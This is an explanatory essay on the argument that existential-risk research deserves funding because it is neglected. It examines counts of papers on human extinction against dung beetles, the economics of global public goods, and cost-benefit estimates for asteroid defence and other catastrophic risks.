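# The neglect of existential-risk research as an argument for funding it

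## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An existential risk is the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed this definition in *Existential Risks* to distinguish such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from, however terrible. For an individual, the equivalent distinction is between having a car stolen and dying in a crash. The most discussed candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

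Since the early 2000s a number of philosophers, economists and donors have argued that work on these risks is a good thing to fund, and that it is good partly because so few people fund it. In outline:

1. A great deal is at stake in existential risk.
2. The world spends very little on studying or reducing it.
3. The first resources that go into a problem achieve the most.
4. So an extra dollar spent here does unusually much good.

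The list usually comes with the explanation that markets and governments have predictable reasons to underspend on survival, so the small sums don't show that the problem is unimportant. People dispute every part of this. The conclusion also assumes that money can make some difference to the problem, which the list does not mention.

### How much is at stake

Most writers measure the stakes by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. A raffle ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $200 has an expected value of $2. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) applies the same calculation to humanity's future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, there is room for about 10 quadrillion lives of normal length. Lowering the chance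 of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point then saves, in expectation, 100 million lives.

The sum assumes that a life counts the same whenever it is lived, and whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject the assumption about people who do not yet exist. Economists routinely reject the one about time, because they discount, which means giving future benefits less weight than present ones, usually by a fixed percentage a year. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit 500 years away shrinks by a factor of about 39 billion. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, pointed out in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that on those terms Christopher Columbus is worth more than all 8 billion people now alive. Leigh thinks that discounting makes sense for streams of income but much less sense for the survival of future generations.

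A different objection grants that future lives matter. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is very high should, on many assumptions, value reducing it less. For example, if humanity has a one-in-five chance of ending in each century, it can expect to survive about four more, and making the present century perfectly safe raises that to five. The extra century is worth having, but it is far less than a billion years. To expect a gain that large, one has to believe that the danger is temporary.

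A less ambitious argument reaches the same starting point and avoids most of this trouble. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today. They rely largely on guesses by another philosopher, Toby Ord, and assume a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent a century, or a little under 2 per cent a decade. Shulman and Thornley reserve the term "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, so the average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 per cent, some ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The guesses could well be wrong, but even if they were cut tenfold, the risk would still be as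 large as that of dying in a car accident, which is widely accepted as a matter for government.

The choice between these routes affects how much the neglect matters. If the calculation includes 10 quadrillion future lives, the stakes outweigh everything else. Bostrom suggests that one might rank even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives for certain, and if he is right, this would hold even if the field were well funded. If only living people count, the stakes are large but comparable with those of other big problems, so the argument depends on neglect to show that an extra dollar would do more good here than elsewhere.

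### How little the world spends

Ord observed that, at least by some measures, the world spends more each year on ice cream than on reducing the risks to future generations. The comparison appears in *Longtermism*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact. The non-profit's *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives more useful figures. Philanthropists give about $1 billion a year to pandemic prevention, and total spending aimed at the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion, while finance for climate projects is about $1.6 trillion. According to the same guide, around 1,000 people work on the alignment and control of AI, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them in check.

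Such numbers depend heavily on where one draws the boundary of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns readers to measure the stakes and the spending for the same problem. If someone takes the stakes from human extinction as a whole but counts only the spending of the few institutes with "existential risk" in their descriptions, the field will look more neglected than it is, since epidemiologists and arms-control negotiators also lower the risk without using the phrase. 80,000 Hours calls such work "indirect effort" and usually leaves it out of the count of resources. It then lowers its estimate of how much an extra dollar would solve, reasoning that other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

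### The next dollar

Even a correct total doesn't show what more money would do. That depends on the marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar or worker, not the average return on those already in place. If two people are carrying a sofa, each does half the work, but a third would add little. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* describes a case in which the average worker in a field produces nearly 10 units of value and one more would produce 5, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to join.

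The problem on which the world should spend the most in total may therefore be a poor place for the next donation, if it already has plenty of money. The neglect argument is about where additional money should go, so someone can accept it and still think that health care should get a far larger share of the world's budget than preventing extinction. The argument can also stop applying if funding grows enough. An older 80,000 Hours article, *The case for reducing existential risks*, said that its writers might switch to another issue if a hundred times as much money went into reducing these risks.

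The usual reason given for why the first dollars do the most good is diminishing returns, which arise because people take the best opportunities first. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* compares a charity's first $500,000 with the step from $4.5 million to $5 million. The first $500,000 probably does more good, because a sensible charity pays for its most important work first. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an essay on how effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) choose causes, gives the example of a rich foundation for sick puppies. The foundation has already paid for all its medical research, so a new donation goes on hiring one more professional puppy cuddler.

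Founders Pledge, which advises donors, applies this reasoning to existential risk. It writes that donors can still find "low-hanging fruit" because global efforts have been inadequate, and it compares these donors to venture capitalists in a large, uncrowded market.

Low spending on a problem is not enough to show that the next dollar would do a lot of good there. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that the curve relating money already spent to the value of the next dollar differs in scale and shape from one problem to another. Ten million dollars might fund all the good ideas in one field but barely equip a laboratory in another. A low total is evidence about the value of the next dollar, but interpreting it requires some knowledge of the field.

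The argument also depends on whether more work would help solve the problem. Perpetual-motion machines would be wonderful to have and nobody funds them, but spending money on them would achieve nothing because they are impossible. The numbered list omits this assumption. The effective altruists' version of the argument includes it as a third factor, called tractability or solvability, alongside importance and neglectedness.

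### Why others do not pay

A critic might cite the small sums as evidence against the argument, since somebody would already be paying for the research if survival mattered so much. Perhaps those who looked into the risks concluded that they were overblown or that nothing could be done about them. This is a fair point in general. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only where others have bad reasons for it, and gives ageing as a doubtful case. Almost two-thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes work on its causes, but one reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve.

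The standard reply for existential risk comes from economics. A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a firework display over a town. A free rider enjoys a public good without helping to pay for it, like a neighbour who watches the fireworks from a balcony but gives nothing to the collection. Human survival is a global public good because it benefits everyone in the world, and whole countries can free-ride on it. 80,000 Hours notes that Americans are about 5 per cent of the world's population, so they would receive only about 5 per cent of the benefit if the United States paid to reduce a global risk. If a safeguard cost $10 billion and was worth $100 billion to the world, Americans would get back about $5 billion. A government that considered only its own citizens would not fund it, and neither would any other government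 in the same position.

The shortfall is worse because the people with the most to gain are in the future and, as Leigh put it in the lecture, cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Bostrom imagines that they would pay the present generation astronomical sums for a little more caution if there were a way to make the trade.

This reply removes an objection, because where people have an incentive to free ride, we would expect low spending even on a grave problem. Low spending is therefore at most weak evidence that the problem is not grave. But the case for high stakes has to rest on something other than low spending, since free riding would equally explain why nobody pays for a trivial global benefit, such as slightly redder sunsets.

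Incentives only partly explain the neglect. Bostrom offered three other reasons in 2002: many of the gravest risks come from technologies that people have only begun to understand, the subject is interdisciplinary and speculative, and people dislike thinking about it. Dislike is a bad reason to neglect a subject, so a donor can hope to fund useful work that others have avoided. The subject's speculative nature is a harder problem for the argument, because it helps explain why scholars stay away but is also a reason to doubt how much they would find out if somebody paid them to study it.

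### Little studied, understudied, worth funding

People who discuss neglect tend to conflate three claims: that scholars have done little work on a subject, that they have done less than it deserves, and that more money for it would do much good.

A topic can be neglected without deserving more attention. Very probably nobody has ever studied the number of buttons on the coats in the lost-property office at Antwerp station, but a grant to count them would be a waste, because the right amount of attention to give them is none. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* makes the same point with a joke about another neglected problem, campaigning to bring back Crystal Pepsi, a discontinued clear cola.

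A subject can also deserve more work without being a good place for money, since some young causes have no organisations to give to. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, wild animal welfare was in roughly this position a few years ago, when it mainly needed competent people to start organisations and could do surprisingly little with extra donations. Conversely, money can do a great deal of good in a field that already receives a lot of it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health, yet its guide cites a finding by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some charities can still save a child's life for about $3,000.

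The three claims therefore need different evidence. A count of papers or dollars can establish that a subject gets little attention. Saying that it gets too little requires a judgment about how much it matters and whether more work could make progress. Recommending a donation requires knowing how the recipient would use the money.

In 2002 Bostrom supported a call for more research on existential risks by remarking that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly. In the 2010s the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) made lack of attention from others a general criterion for choosing causes, and 80,000 Hours developed the method further with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom had founded. Coefficient Giving's current rule, set out in *Strategic Cause Selection* without mention of Bostrom, is to prefer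 causes that get less attention, other things equal, though it will also fund work in a crowded field if the problem is important enough.

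## Bostrom's claim in 2002 that scholars ignored human extinction, and later counts of papers

### Earlier complaints

When Bostrom wrote in 2002, there was already at least one serious book on human extinction and some journalism, besides whatever specialists had written about particular dangers. The philosopher John Leslie had published *The End of the World*, on the science and ethics of extinction, in 1996. Bostrom called it excellent, referred readers to its first two chapters for a fuller account of several of the dangers, and thanked Leslie for comments on his own paper. His notes also mention two magazine articles from 2000, a *Discover* piece on twenty ways the world could end and a much-disputed essay by Bill Joy in *Wired*.

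Some of those specialists were already complaining about how few they were. *Watching over the night* (2004), in the magazine *Astronomy*, quotes the NASA scientist David Morrison as remarking that, on a typical night, more people work behind the counter of your local McDonald's than search the world's skies for dangerous asteroids. The article gives no date or occasion for the remark, which would have fitted the early 1990s but, according to the article, was no longer true by 2004. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the hazard had very little recognition or support outside the committee when he first came before it in 1993, with a NASA workshop's proposal to search for asteroids large enough to endanger civilisation.

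Morrison's remark resembles the one Bostrom later made. Bostrom knew Morrison's work, since he cites a 1994 chapter by Morrison and others on asteroid impacts, but his paper doesn't show that he borrowed the comparison. Morrison's remark is better evidence of neglect than Bostrom's. Morrison counted people who did one specific job, so anyone could have checked his figure by calling the observatories, and it stopped being true when more teams joined the search.

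### The dung fly

Bostrom presented a first version of his paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. In the published version, he writes that scholars have done more work on "the life-habits of the dung fly" than on existential risks. He concedes that researchers always say their field needs more research, but insists that this time it is true. He asks for detailed studies of particular risks and for general work on the ethics, methods and policy questions that the risks have in common.

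None of the paper's 104 references supports this sentence, and Bostrom gives no count of the work on either subject. Whether he was right depends on what qualifies as work on existential risks. Later in the paper he mentions a "vast literature" on the strategy and politics of nuclear war, to which he says he has nothing to add. He regards nuclear war as an existential risk, and in his rough ranking of the sudden disasters most likely to cause extinction he puts it second, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. If books and papers on nuclear war qualify, there must be far more work on existential risks than on the dung fly.

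The sentence is plausible only if it refers to work on existential risks as a class, or on whether a particular disaster would kill everyone. Even nuclear scholars may have done little work of the second kind. Bostrom notes that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war were not well known, and those effects would largely determine whether anyone survived.

Bostrom returns to the point when he lists the features that make existential risks worth treating as a separate category. The list includes the size of the harm, the impossibility of learning by trial and error, and the stake that all future generations have in the outcome. It ends with "the comparative neglect of the whole area". Neglect differs from the other features because it would disappear if enough scholars studied extinction, while the loss would remain just as large and just as hard to learn from. Bostrom was describing scholarship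 around 2002, so anyone who repeats the description later has to check whether it still holds.

Bostrom gave three explanations for the neglect: the technologies are new, the subject is speculative and crosses disciplines, and people dislike thinking about it. The third is the least convincing, because few subjects are more depressing than nuclear war, and by his own account scholars had written about that at enormous length.

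The newness of the risks explains more of the neglect. Nuclear weapons were over fifty years old in 2002, but two of the dangers that worried Bostrom most, self-replicating robots the size of bacteria and AI far more capable than people, did not yet exist. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he added that many of the key concepts were also recent, and that this late start helped explain why the field was still primitive. He allowed that there may have been relatively little need to think about existential risk in general until recently, because most of the biggest risks still seemed to lie many years ahead. This explanation is fairly innocent, because scholars were not ignoring a danger if nobody could yet describe it.

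The difficulty of the subject probably matters too, since a hard subject is risky for a young academic who needs publications. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that the biggest existential risks do not suit "plug-and-play" research methods. He also thought that some of the theory needed to assess them was unsettled, including how to reason from the fact that we are here to observe anything. If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be around to record it, so the absence of such disasters in our past is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

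Bostrom's 2002 paper gives two more explanations for the neglect. The first is that safety from extinction is a global public good, which markets may undersupply. The second is that work on existential risk gives people less of a warm feeling than other good causes, because the goal is abstract and the risks are not yet making anyone suffer. He suggests that society should give more credit to people who devote their time and resources to "global safety".

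In a footnote, Bostrom also uses this neglect to argue for funding. He writes that an extra million dollars would greatly increase the research on existential risks, but would be "like a drop in the ocean" if it went to world peace. This is already an argument about the effect of additional money. A million dollars will buy a lot of research in a field that has almost none, but Bostrom does not estimate how much safer that research would make anyone.

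### Beetles, Star Trek and zinc oxalate

Eleven years later, Bostrom replaced his quip with a chart of search results from Scopus, a database of academic publications. He had searched in August 2012 for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". He presented the chart as a sign of how little academic attention existential risks receive compared with less important topics.

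The chart shows bars on a scale from 0 to 1,000, without exact totals. Even the most studied of the four topics therefore had at most about 1,000 papers. That is few for a database that covers most of science, so Bostrom was comparing a very small literature with other small ones.

The chart also doesn't test Bostrom's 2002 claim, which compared the amount of scholarly work on existential risks with the amount on dung flies. It counts papers on human extinction and dung beetles instead. The change from existential risks to human extinction matters more, because Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. A worldwide tyranny that never ended could also be one, and a paper about it would not need to mention extinction.

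A larger problem is that the phrases do not work equally well as search terms. Papers on dung beetles almost always contain the words "dung beetle", but epidemiologists can do work that bears on extinction risk without ever writing "human extinction". The search therefore finds nearly all the research on dung beetles but an unknown fraction of the research relevant to human extinction. The missing research matters by Bostrom's own reasoning, since he wrote in 2002 that measures that contain ordinary epidemics would also reduce the risk of the worst ones.

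Bostrom acknowledges in a note to the passage that much academic work exists on individual risks. Read with that note, the chart supports the modest claim that few scholars had written about human extinction under that name, but most people who see the chart will draw a stronger conclusion.

The modest claim still has some value. Expertise in flu vaccines and in missile warning systems is not enough to decide which danger a government should spend money on first, or whether a country weakened by one disaster could survive another. Answering such questions requires studying the risks together, and searching for general terms is a reasonable way to find out how many people do that.

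### Counting again with more words

The comparison caught on. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that there were more academic papers on dung beetles than on the fate of *Homo sapiens*, and the news site Vox quoted him. This prompted a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, which reports a series of Google Scholar searches made on 4 February 2019 and limited to publications since 2018.

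| Search terms | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| The same three, plus terms for asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and dangerous gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 |

Adding search terms for risks was alone enough to cut the ratio of beetle results to risk results from about four to one to about three to two. The writer then excluded citations, which are works that Google Scholar lists only because other works refer to them. The beetle results fell to 1,080, while the results of the longest risk search hardly changed and now outnumbered them.

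Then the writer read a sample of the papers. The dung beetle papers were all on topic, but many of the others had nothing to do with risks to humanity. Other searches meant to close the gap had similar problems. Dropping the word "global" from "global catastrophic risk" produced almost as many results as dung beetles had, but insurers use "catastrophic risk" for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" produced more than twice as many results as dung beetles had, but nearly all were about natural history. The writer concluded that dung beetles were still the subject of more papers.

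Even the longest of these searches has no terms for nuclear war, pandemics or AI. Adding "nuclear war" might well have settled the comparison, but it would also have brought in a lot of diplomatic history unrelated to human survival. Broadening a search to find more of the relevant work also brings in more irrelevant papers, so a keyword count can't reliably measure the size of this literature unless somebody also reads the results.

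The post reasonably takes the numbers to suggest that more people are paid to study the kind of biology that includes dung beetles, and that papers on it are easier to publish. It treats them as a poor measure of total effort, because governments and others outside universities probably spend far more time and money on human extinction than on beetles. The writer explains the difference by how easy each subject is to start studying. A student who wants to study dung beetles can get some traps, follow a professor to a national park and start collecting. Few courses teach human extinction, and in 2019 hardly anyone had listed open questions for a beginner to try.

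There is also the complaint that the beetles have done nothing to deserve this. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, written when the 2013 paper came out, called the comparison "amusingly wrong-headed". If a topic exists, the magazine argued, somebody will make it their life's work, and Bostrom should leave other legitimate research out of his campaign. (It gave snowboarding as one of his examples. The journal's chart has no snowboarding, so the magazine may have seen another version.)

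Popular Science is right that dung beetles are worth studying, partly because they bury a great deal of manure. But Bostrom had only called the other topics less important, and his argument doesn't require any entomologist to stop work. The complaint does point towards a real weakness, because nobody has said why the number of beetle papers should be the standard. The right number of papers on a topic depends partly on how much people would learn from the next one. There are thousands of species of dung beetle, and a biologist can catch and watch them and report something new. If the hundredth paper on human extinction mostly repeated the other ninety-nine, scholars with excellent priorities might still publish more about beetles. A bar chart cannot show that scholars should write more about extinction, because that would require pointing to good questions that nobody is working on.

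### Reading the papers

The most thorough attempt to find the relevant work began at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020) searched Scopus for 29 words and phrases, including "existential risk", "doomsday" and "end of the world", and also searched papers' reference lists for eight of them. They then asked volunteers to read the titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant.

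Under the volunteers' written guidelines, a relevant publication had to be explicitly about a global risk that could kill roughly 10 million people or more, end civilisation or wipe out the species, and it had to discuss the risk itself, for example how likely it was or how to manage it. The guidelines included studies of the probability of an asteroid strike that would cause human extinction, but excluded studies of the geological traces of an ancient strike and publications about art, fiction and religion.

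By the end of August 2018 the database held 12,635 publications, and 51 people had assessed 10,001 of them. Of the assessed publications, 2,313 (23 per cent) had been marked as relevant by at least one person. Counting every search result would therefore have exaggerated the size of the relevant literature more than fourfold.

Reading the abstracts left some doubt about which publications were relevant, because the readers disagreed. Of the 5,961 publications that at least two people had assessed, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 had two or more. Requiring one vote instead of two therefore makes the literature nearly three times as large. The disagreement did not surprise Shackelford and colleagues, since the field is new and its boundaries are unclear.

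They also trained a neural network on the volunteers' decisions to predict which new papers would be relevant. At its most inclusive setting, it found about 96 per cent of the relevant papers in a test, but only about a quarter of the papers it selected were relevant. At its strictest, half of the papers it selected were relevant, and it missed half of the relevant papers. Using the network could reduce the amount people had to read, but they still had to judge which papers belonged to the field. CSER has used it for monthly updates to the bibliography since June 2019.

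Shackelford and colleagues note that Bostrom once suggested there were fewer publications on human extinction than on dung beetles. But they write that the literature on the subject as a whole is "voluminous" and growing exponentially, and elsewhere they call it overwhelming. Hardly anyone wrote about the subject in 2002, but by 2020 people at one of the field's main centres were complaining that they could not keep up with the reading.

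Both complaints can be fair. Bostrom was mostly talking about research on existential risk as a subject of its own, whereas Shackelford and colleagues also collected relevant work from established fields such as climate science, biosecurity and philosophy. Their complaint is an incomplete answer to the chart, though, because they used 29 search terms and a team of readers to find work on risks to humanity but did not run a new search for beetles.

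The claim of exponential growth is also somewhat overstated. The curve they fitted to the data is quadratic, so it rises by a larger amount each year but not by a constant percentage. It implies more than 100 relevant papers a year by 2017. They were also surprised to find that publications seemed to rise rapidly after 2000 and fall rapidly after 2010, which is hard to reconcile with exponential growth.

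### From ten papers a year to 150

A more recent review has the advantage of a simple inclusion rule. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic work, in July 2024 for every document that contained "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. The second phrase usually means a risk of killing a large share of humanity or doing comparable harm worldwide, whether or not people could recover.

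Next they grouped the documents by shared references, assuming that papers which cite the same works are probably about the same thing. They set aside documents with few or no shared references, and the smallest groups. Then they read titles and abstracts and removed groups whose papers used the words in another sense, such as an illness's threat to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and a "foundations" cluster that contains Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers.

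The number of documents rose from around 10 a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, growing by about 23 per cent a year. The yearly figures still include some documents that mention the risks only in passing and a few on other subjects.

Some of the growth must come from the spread of the vocabulary. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and "global catastrophic risk" became common through a book he edited with Milan Ćirković in 2008. A count that starts soon after a phrase is coined will almost certainly rise, even if scholars are only renaming work they would have done anyway. Jehn and colleagues reply in effect that the Cambridge bibliography shows the same overall trend. This is better evidence, because people select its papers by subject and don't require either phrase, but the fall after 2010 in the 2018 version somewhat weakens it.

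Even after its growth, the field is small enough for one event to disrupt it. The yearly number of papers dipped in 2020, although scientific output as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased, while the number in each of the other clusters fell or stayed flat. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers set aside their other work to study COVID-19. A large field would have had enough other researchers to keep the remaining subjects going.

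A few people and places also produce much of the work. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for about 60 per cent of the publications, and small groups wrote most of the papers in the foundations cluster and in another on food supplies after a disaster. Many of the most prolific authors worked at one of four institutes, and one of them, the Future of Humanity Institute, has since closed. Jehn belongs to another, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and several of the co-authors belong to a third, CSER, so the people who counted the papers mostly work in the field themselves. A donor who thinks of 150 papers a year as the work of 150 independent scholars will overestimate how well covered the subject is.

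Nuclear war, however, has no cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues find this interesting, given how long scholars have studied nuclear war. The cluster is probably missing because most specialists in nuclear strategy don't call their subject an existential risk or cite the people who do. If so, a search for the existential-risk field's own vocabulary still misses most of the vast literature that Bostrom mentioned in 2002. Jehn and colleagues say that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the part that uses the two terms.

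The clusters are also relevant to a worry that Bostrom raised in 2013. He wrote that if more resources became available, too much might go to relatively minor risks that an established discipline could study with familiar methods. He thought the more important areas were machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, future synthetic biology and risks related to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. He also feared that research would shift towards catastrophes with little chance of ending humanity.

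The papers so far only partly match Bostrom's priorities. AI has the most papers of any single risk, which is roughly what he wanted, and there is a cluster on new biotechnologies. Climate change is a close second to AI, although in 2002 he classed moderate global warming among the disasters that humanity could endure. Nanotechnology and totalitarianism have no clusters. Someone who shares Bostrom's priorities could therefore accept that the field has grown fifteenfold and still think that parts of it have almost no research, while someone who finds nanotechnology far-fetched would approve of spending the money elsewhere.

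The figures for AI need particular care because only some of the papers counted are meant to make AI safer. The AI cluster also includes papers arguing that the danger is overstated, papers on the use of AI in government offices, and papers on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. The search misses technical work that uses neither phrase.

For the same reasons, these numbers cannot be used to calculate the share of AI research that goes to safety. That would require dividing a count of safety papers by a count of all AI papers, and the result would depend heavily on how safety research is defined. For example, a paper on stopping a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions might count as safety research, or as ordinary product work that the chatbot's maker would have paid for anyway.

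## Why markets and governments are said to underspend on survival, 2002 to 2026

Counts of papers can show that few scholars study human extinction, but they don't explain why. The explanation that later writers have developed furthest is the economic one, which takes up a single sentence of Bostrom's 2002 paper: protection from existential risk is a global public good, so the market may undersupply it. (Anyone who wants to check the sentence needs the journal's PDF, because the HTML version drops the list that contains it.)

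This claim about markets is hard to dispute, but it shows only that governments have to do most of the spending on survival, not that the world spends too little. Armies are public goods too, and governments pay for them out of taxes. Bostrom next remarks that existential risks threaten everybody and may require international action. Governments might therefore spend too little as well, since none of them can tax the whole world.

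In 2013 Bostrom added that reducing existential risk benefits all generations as well as all countries. Even a world state would capture only a small part of the benefit, because most of it would go to future generations, who cannot pay for it.

### A worked example

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that spending *s* on safety is worth *W* ln(*s*) to the world, where ln is the natural logarithm and *W* is $100 billion. These are logarithmic returns, so every doubling of the budget brings the same benefit, about $69 billion. An extra dollar brings *W*/*s* dollars of benefit, which is $2 at a budget of $50 billion and 50 cents at $200 billion. The world should keep spending until an extra dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit, which happens at $100 billion.

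Now suppose there is no world government and the largest country receives 20 per cent of the benefit. Each dollar spent is worth only a fifth as much to that country as to the world, so it stops at $20 billion. A country with 10 per cent of the benefit would have spent $10 billion if nobody else had spent anything. But once the largest country has spent $20 billion, another dollar would bring the smaller country only 50 cents, so it spends nothing, and neither does any country with a smaller share. Going from $20 billion to $100 billion would cost $80 billion and bring the world about $161 billion in benefits, but the largest country would receive only $32 billion of that, so it has no selfish reason to spend more.

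Counting future generations widens the gap. Suppose the $100 billion measured only the value to people now alive, and that this is one thousandth of all the value at stake. A world state acting only for its living citizens would end free riding between countries and spend the full $100 billion. The best total for everyone, including future generations, would be $100 trillion, which is a thousand times as much and roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

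That last figure is a reason to doubt the formula. With logarithmic returns, useful projects never run out, so stakes a thousand times as high justify a budget a thousand times as large. If instead each $10 billion removed half of the remaining avoidable danger, stakes a thousand times as high would justify only about ten more halvings, or an extra $100 billion. The country with a fifth of the benefit would stop about $23 billion short of the best total, however large that total was. Bostrom's argument gives good reason to expect governments acting separately to spend too little, but the size of the shortfall depends on how fast useful projects run out, which nobody has measured.

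### Pricing an asteroid

To show that a budget is too small, one has to put a price on the disaster it is meant to prevent. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge known for applying economics to law, tried this in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Resources for the Future's *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* describes his rule of thumb that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. Posner mostly used the rule in reverse, as the law professor Edward Parson explains in *The Big One* (2007), an often exasperated review. He divided the government's annual spending by the cost of the disaster to get the annual probability at which that spending would be about right. If scientists think the true probability is much higher, the government should spend more.

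At the time, the United States spent about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Posner put the cost of an impact that killed everyone at $600 trillion, which makes $4 million the right budget if the chance of such an impact is about 1 in 150 million a year. Asteroids large enough to do this, about 10 kilometres across, hit the Earth every 50 to 100 million years, so the budget looked roughly adequate. But he put the cost of a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion. For that impact, $4 million was the right budget only if the chance was about 1 in 750 million a year, and the estimate was about 1 in 250,000. By the rule of thumb, the government should have been spending about $12 billion a year.

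The death of a quarter of humanity costs five times as much here as the death of everyone, because Posner valued a life at $2 million for the smaller asteroid but only $50,000 for the larger one. He argued that people care much less about risks below one in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons for the lower value persuasive. At the ordinary value of a life, the larger asteroid would also justify more spending, so the lower value weakened Posner's own case.

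Future people hardly enter into Posner's calculation. He reaches $600 trillion by pricing 6 billion deaths and doubling the total to allow for future lives not lived, so the whole future of humanity counts as one more world population. He needs no discount rate for asteroids, because he compares one year's spending with the chance of an impact in that same year. Elsewhere he discounts at 3 per cent. He sketches some alternatives to ordinary discounting but, according to Parson, doesn't use them.

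A more serious fault is that the rule leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. If nothing can make a disaster less likely, the right budget is zero, however terrible the disaster is. The right budget is also small if a cheap measure would remove the risk, because it is then just the price of that measure. Parson shows that the missing term is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is always 0.1, the right ratio of spending to damage is a tenth of what Posner's rule requires. This barely changes the conclusion for the two-kilometre asteroid, since a tenth of $12 billion is still 300 times what the government was spending.

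Posner worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might start a reaction that turned the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. He assumed a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, which put the expected cost at about $500 million over the machine's life and turned a net benefit of $400 million into a loss. Parson points out that physicists at the European laboratory CERN had put the upper limit at 1 in 500 million, which reduces the expected cost to about $10 million. Parson agrees that the United States should do more about bioterrorism, but much of what it could do involves restricting research and giving the police more powers, and a larger budget doesn't settle whether to do that.

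Posner also priced each disaster separately. In work summarised by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show why this can mislead. If society removed the threat of catastrophic climate change, it should be more willing to live with other risks, and so would pay less for asteroid defence, even though asteroids would be as dangerous as before.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny, then a doctoral student in health economics, assessed asteroid defence like a medicine, by its cost per year of life saved. He imagined a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at a time, the system would save an expected 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 each. Even if humanity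 had only 1,000 years left, the cost would be $4,000 per year of life. American researchers often consider a medical intervention good value at up to $50,000 per year of healthy life.

Matheny gave distant years of life the same weight as present ones, and argued that the usual reasons for discounting do not apply to postponing extinction. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the whole future is worth about as much as the next 20 years, and saving a year of life costs about $200,000 instead of $2.50. The comparison with medicine is also a little unfair, because people set the medical threshold without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley object to applying that threshold to benefits that include future generations, because a government that funded everything that passed such a test would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

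RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation of this kind with an implausible result. It values three quadrillion future people at $50,000 each, so extinction would cost $150 quintillion. That would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world economy. The figure is so high partly because it assumes a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of such an asteroid arriving, which is far too high for one that would kill everybody. At 1 in 100 million, the figure drops to $1.5 trillion, which is still far too large a budget for telescopes.

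### Leaving out the future

Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot use an argument that would require extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, because voters would reject it. So they apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution, and count only American lives.

They propose a package of measures for the US government to fund over ten years. About $300 billion would go toward countering biological threats, including prototype vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor waterways and sewage for new pathogens. Nuclear risk and AI safety would get up to $10 billion each. The total is about $320 billion, but they budget $400 billion.

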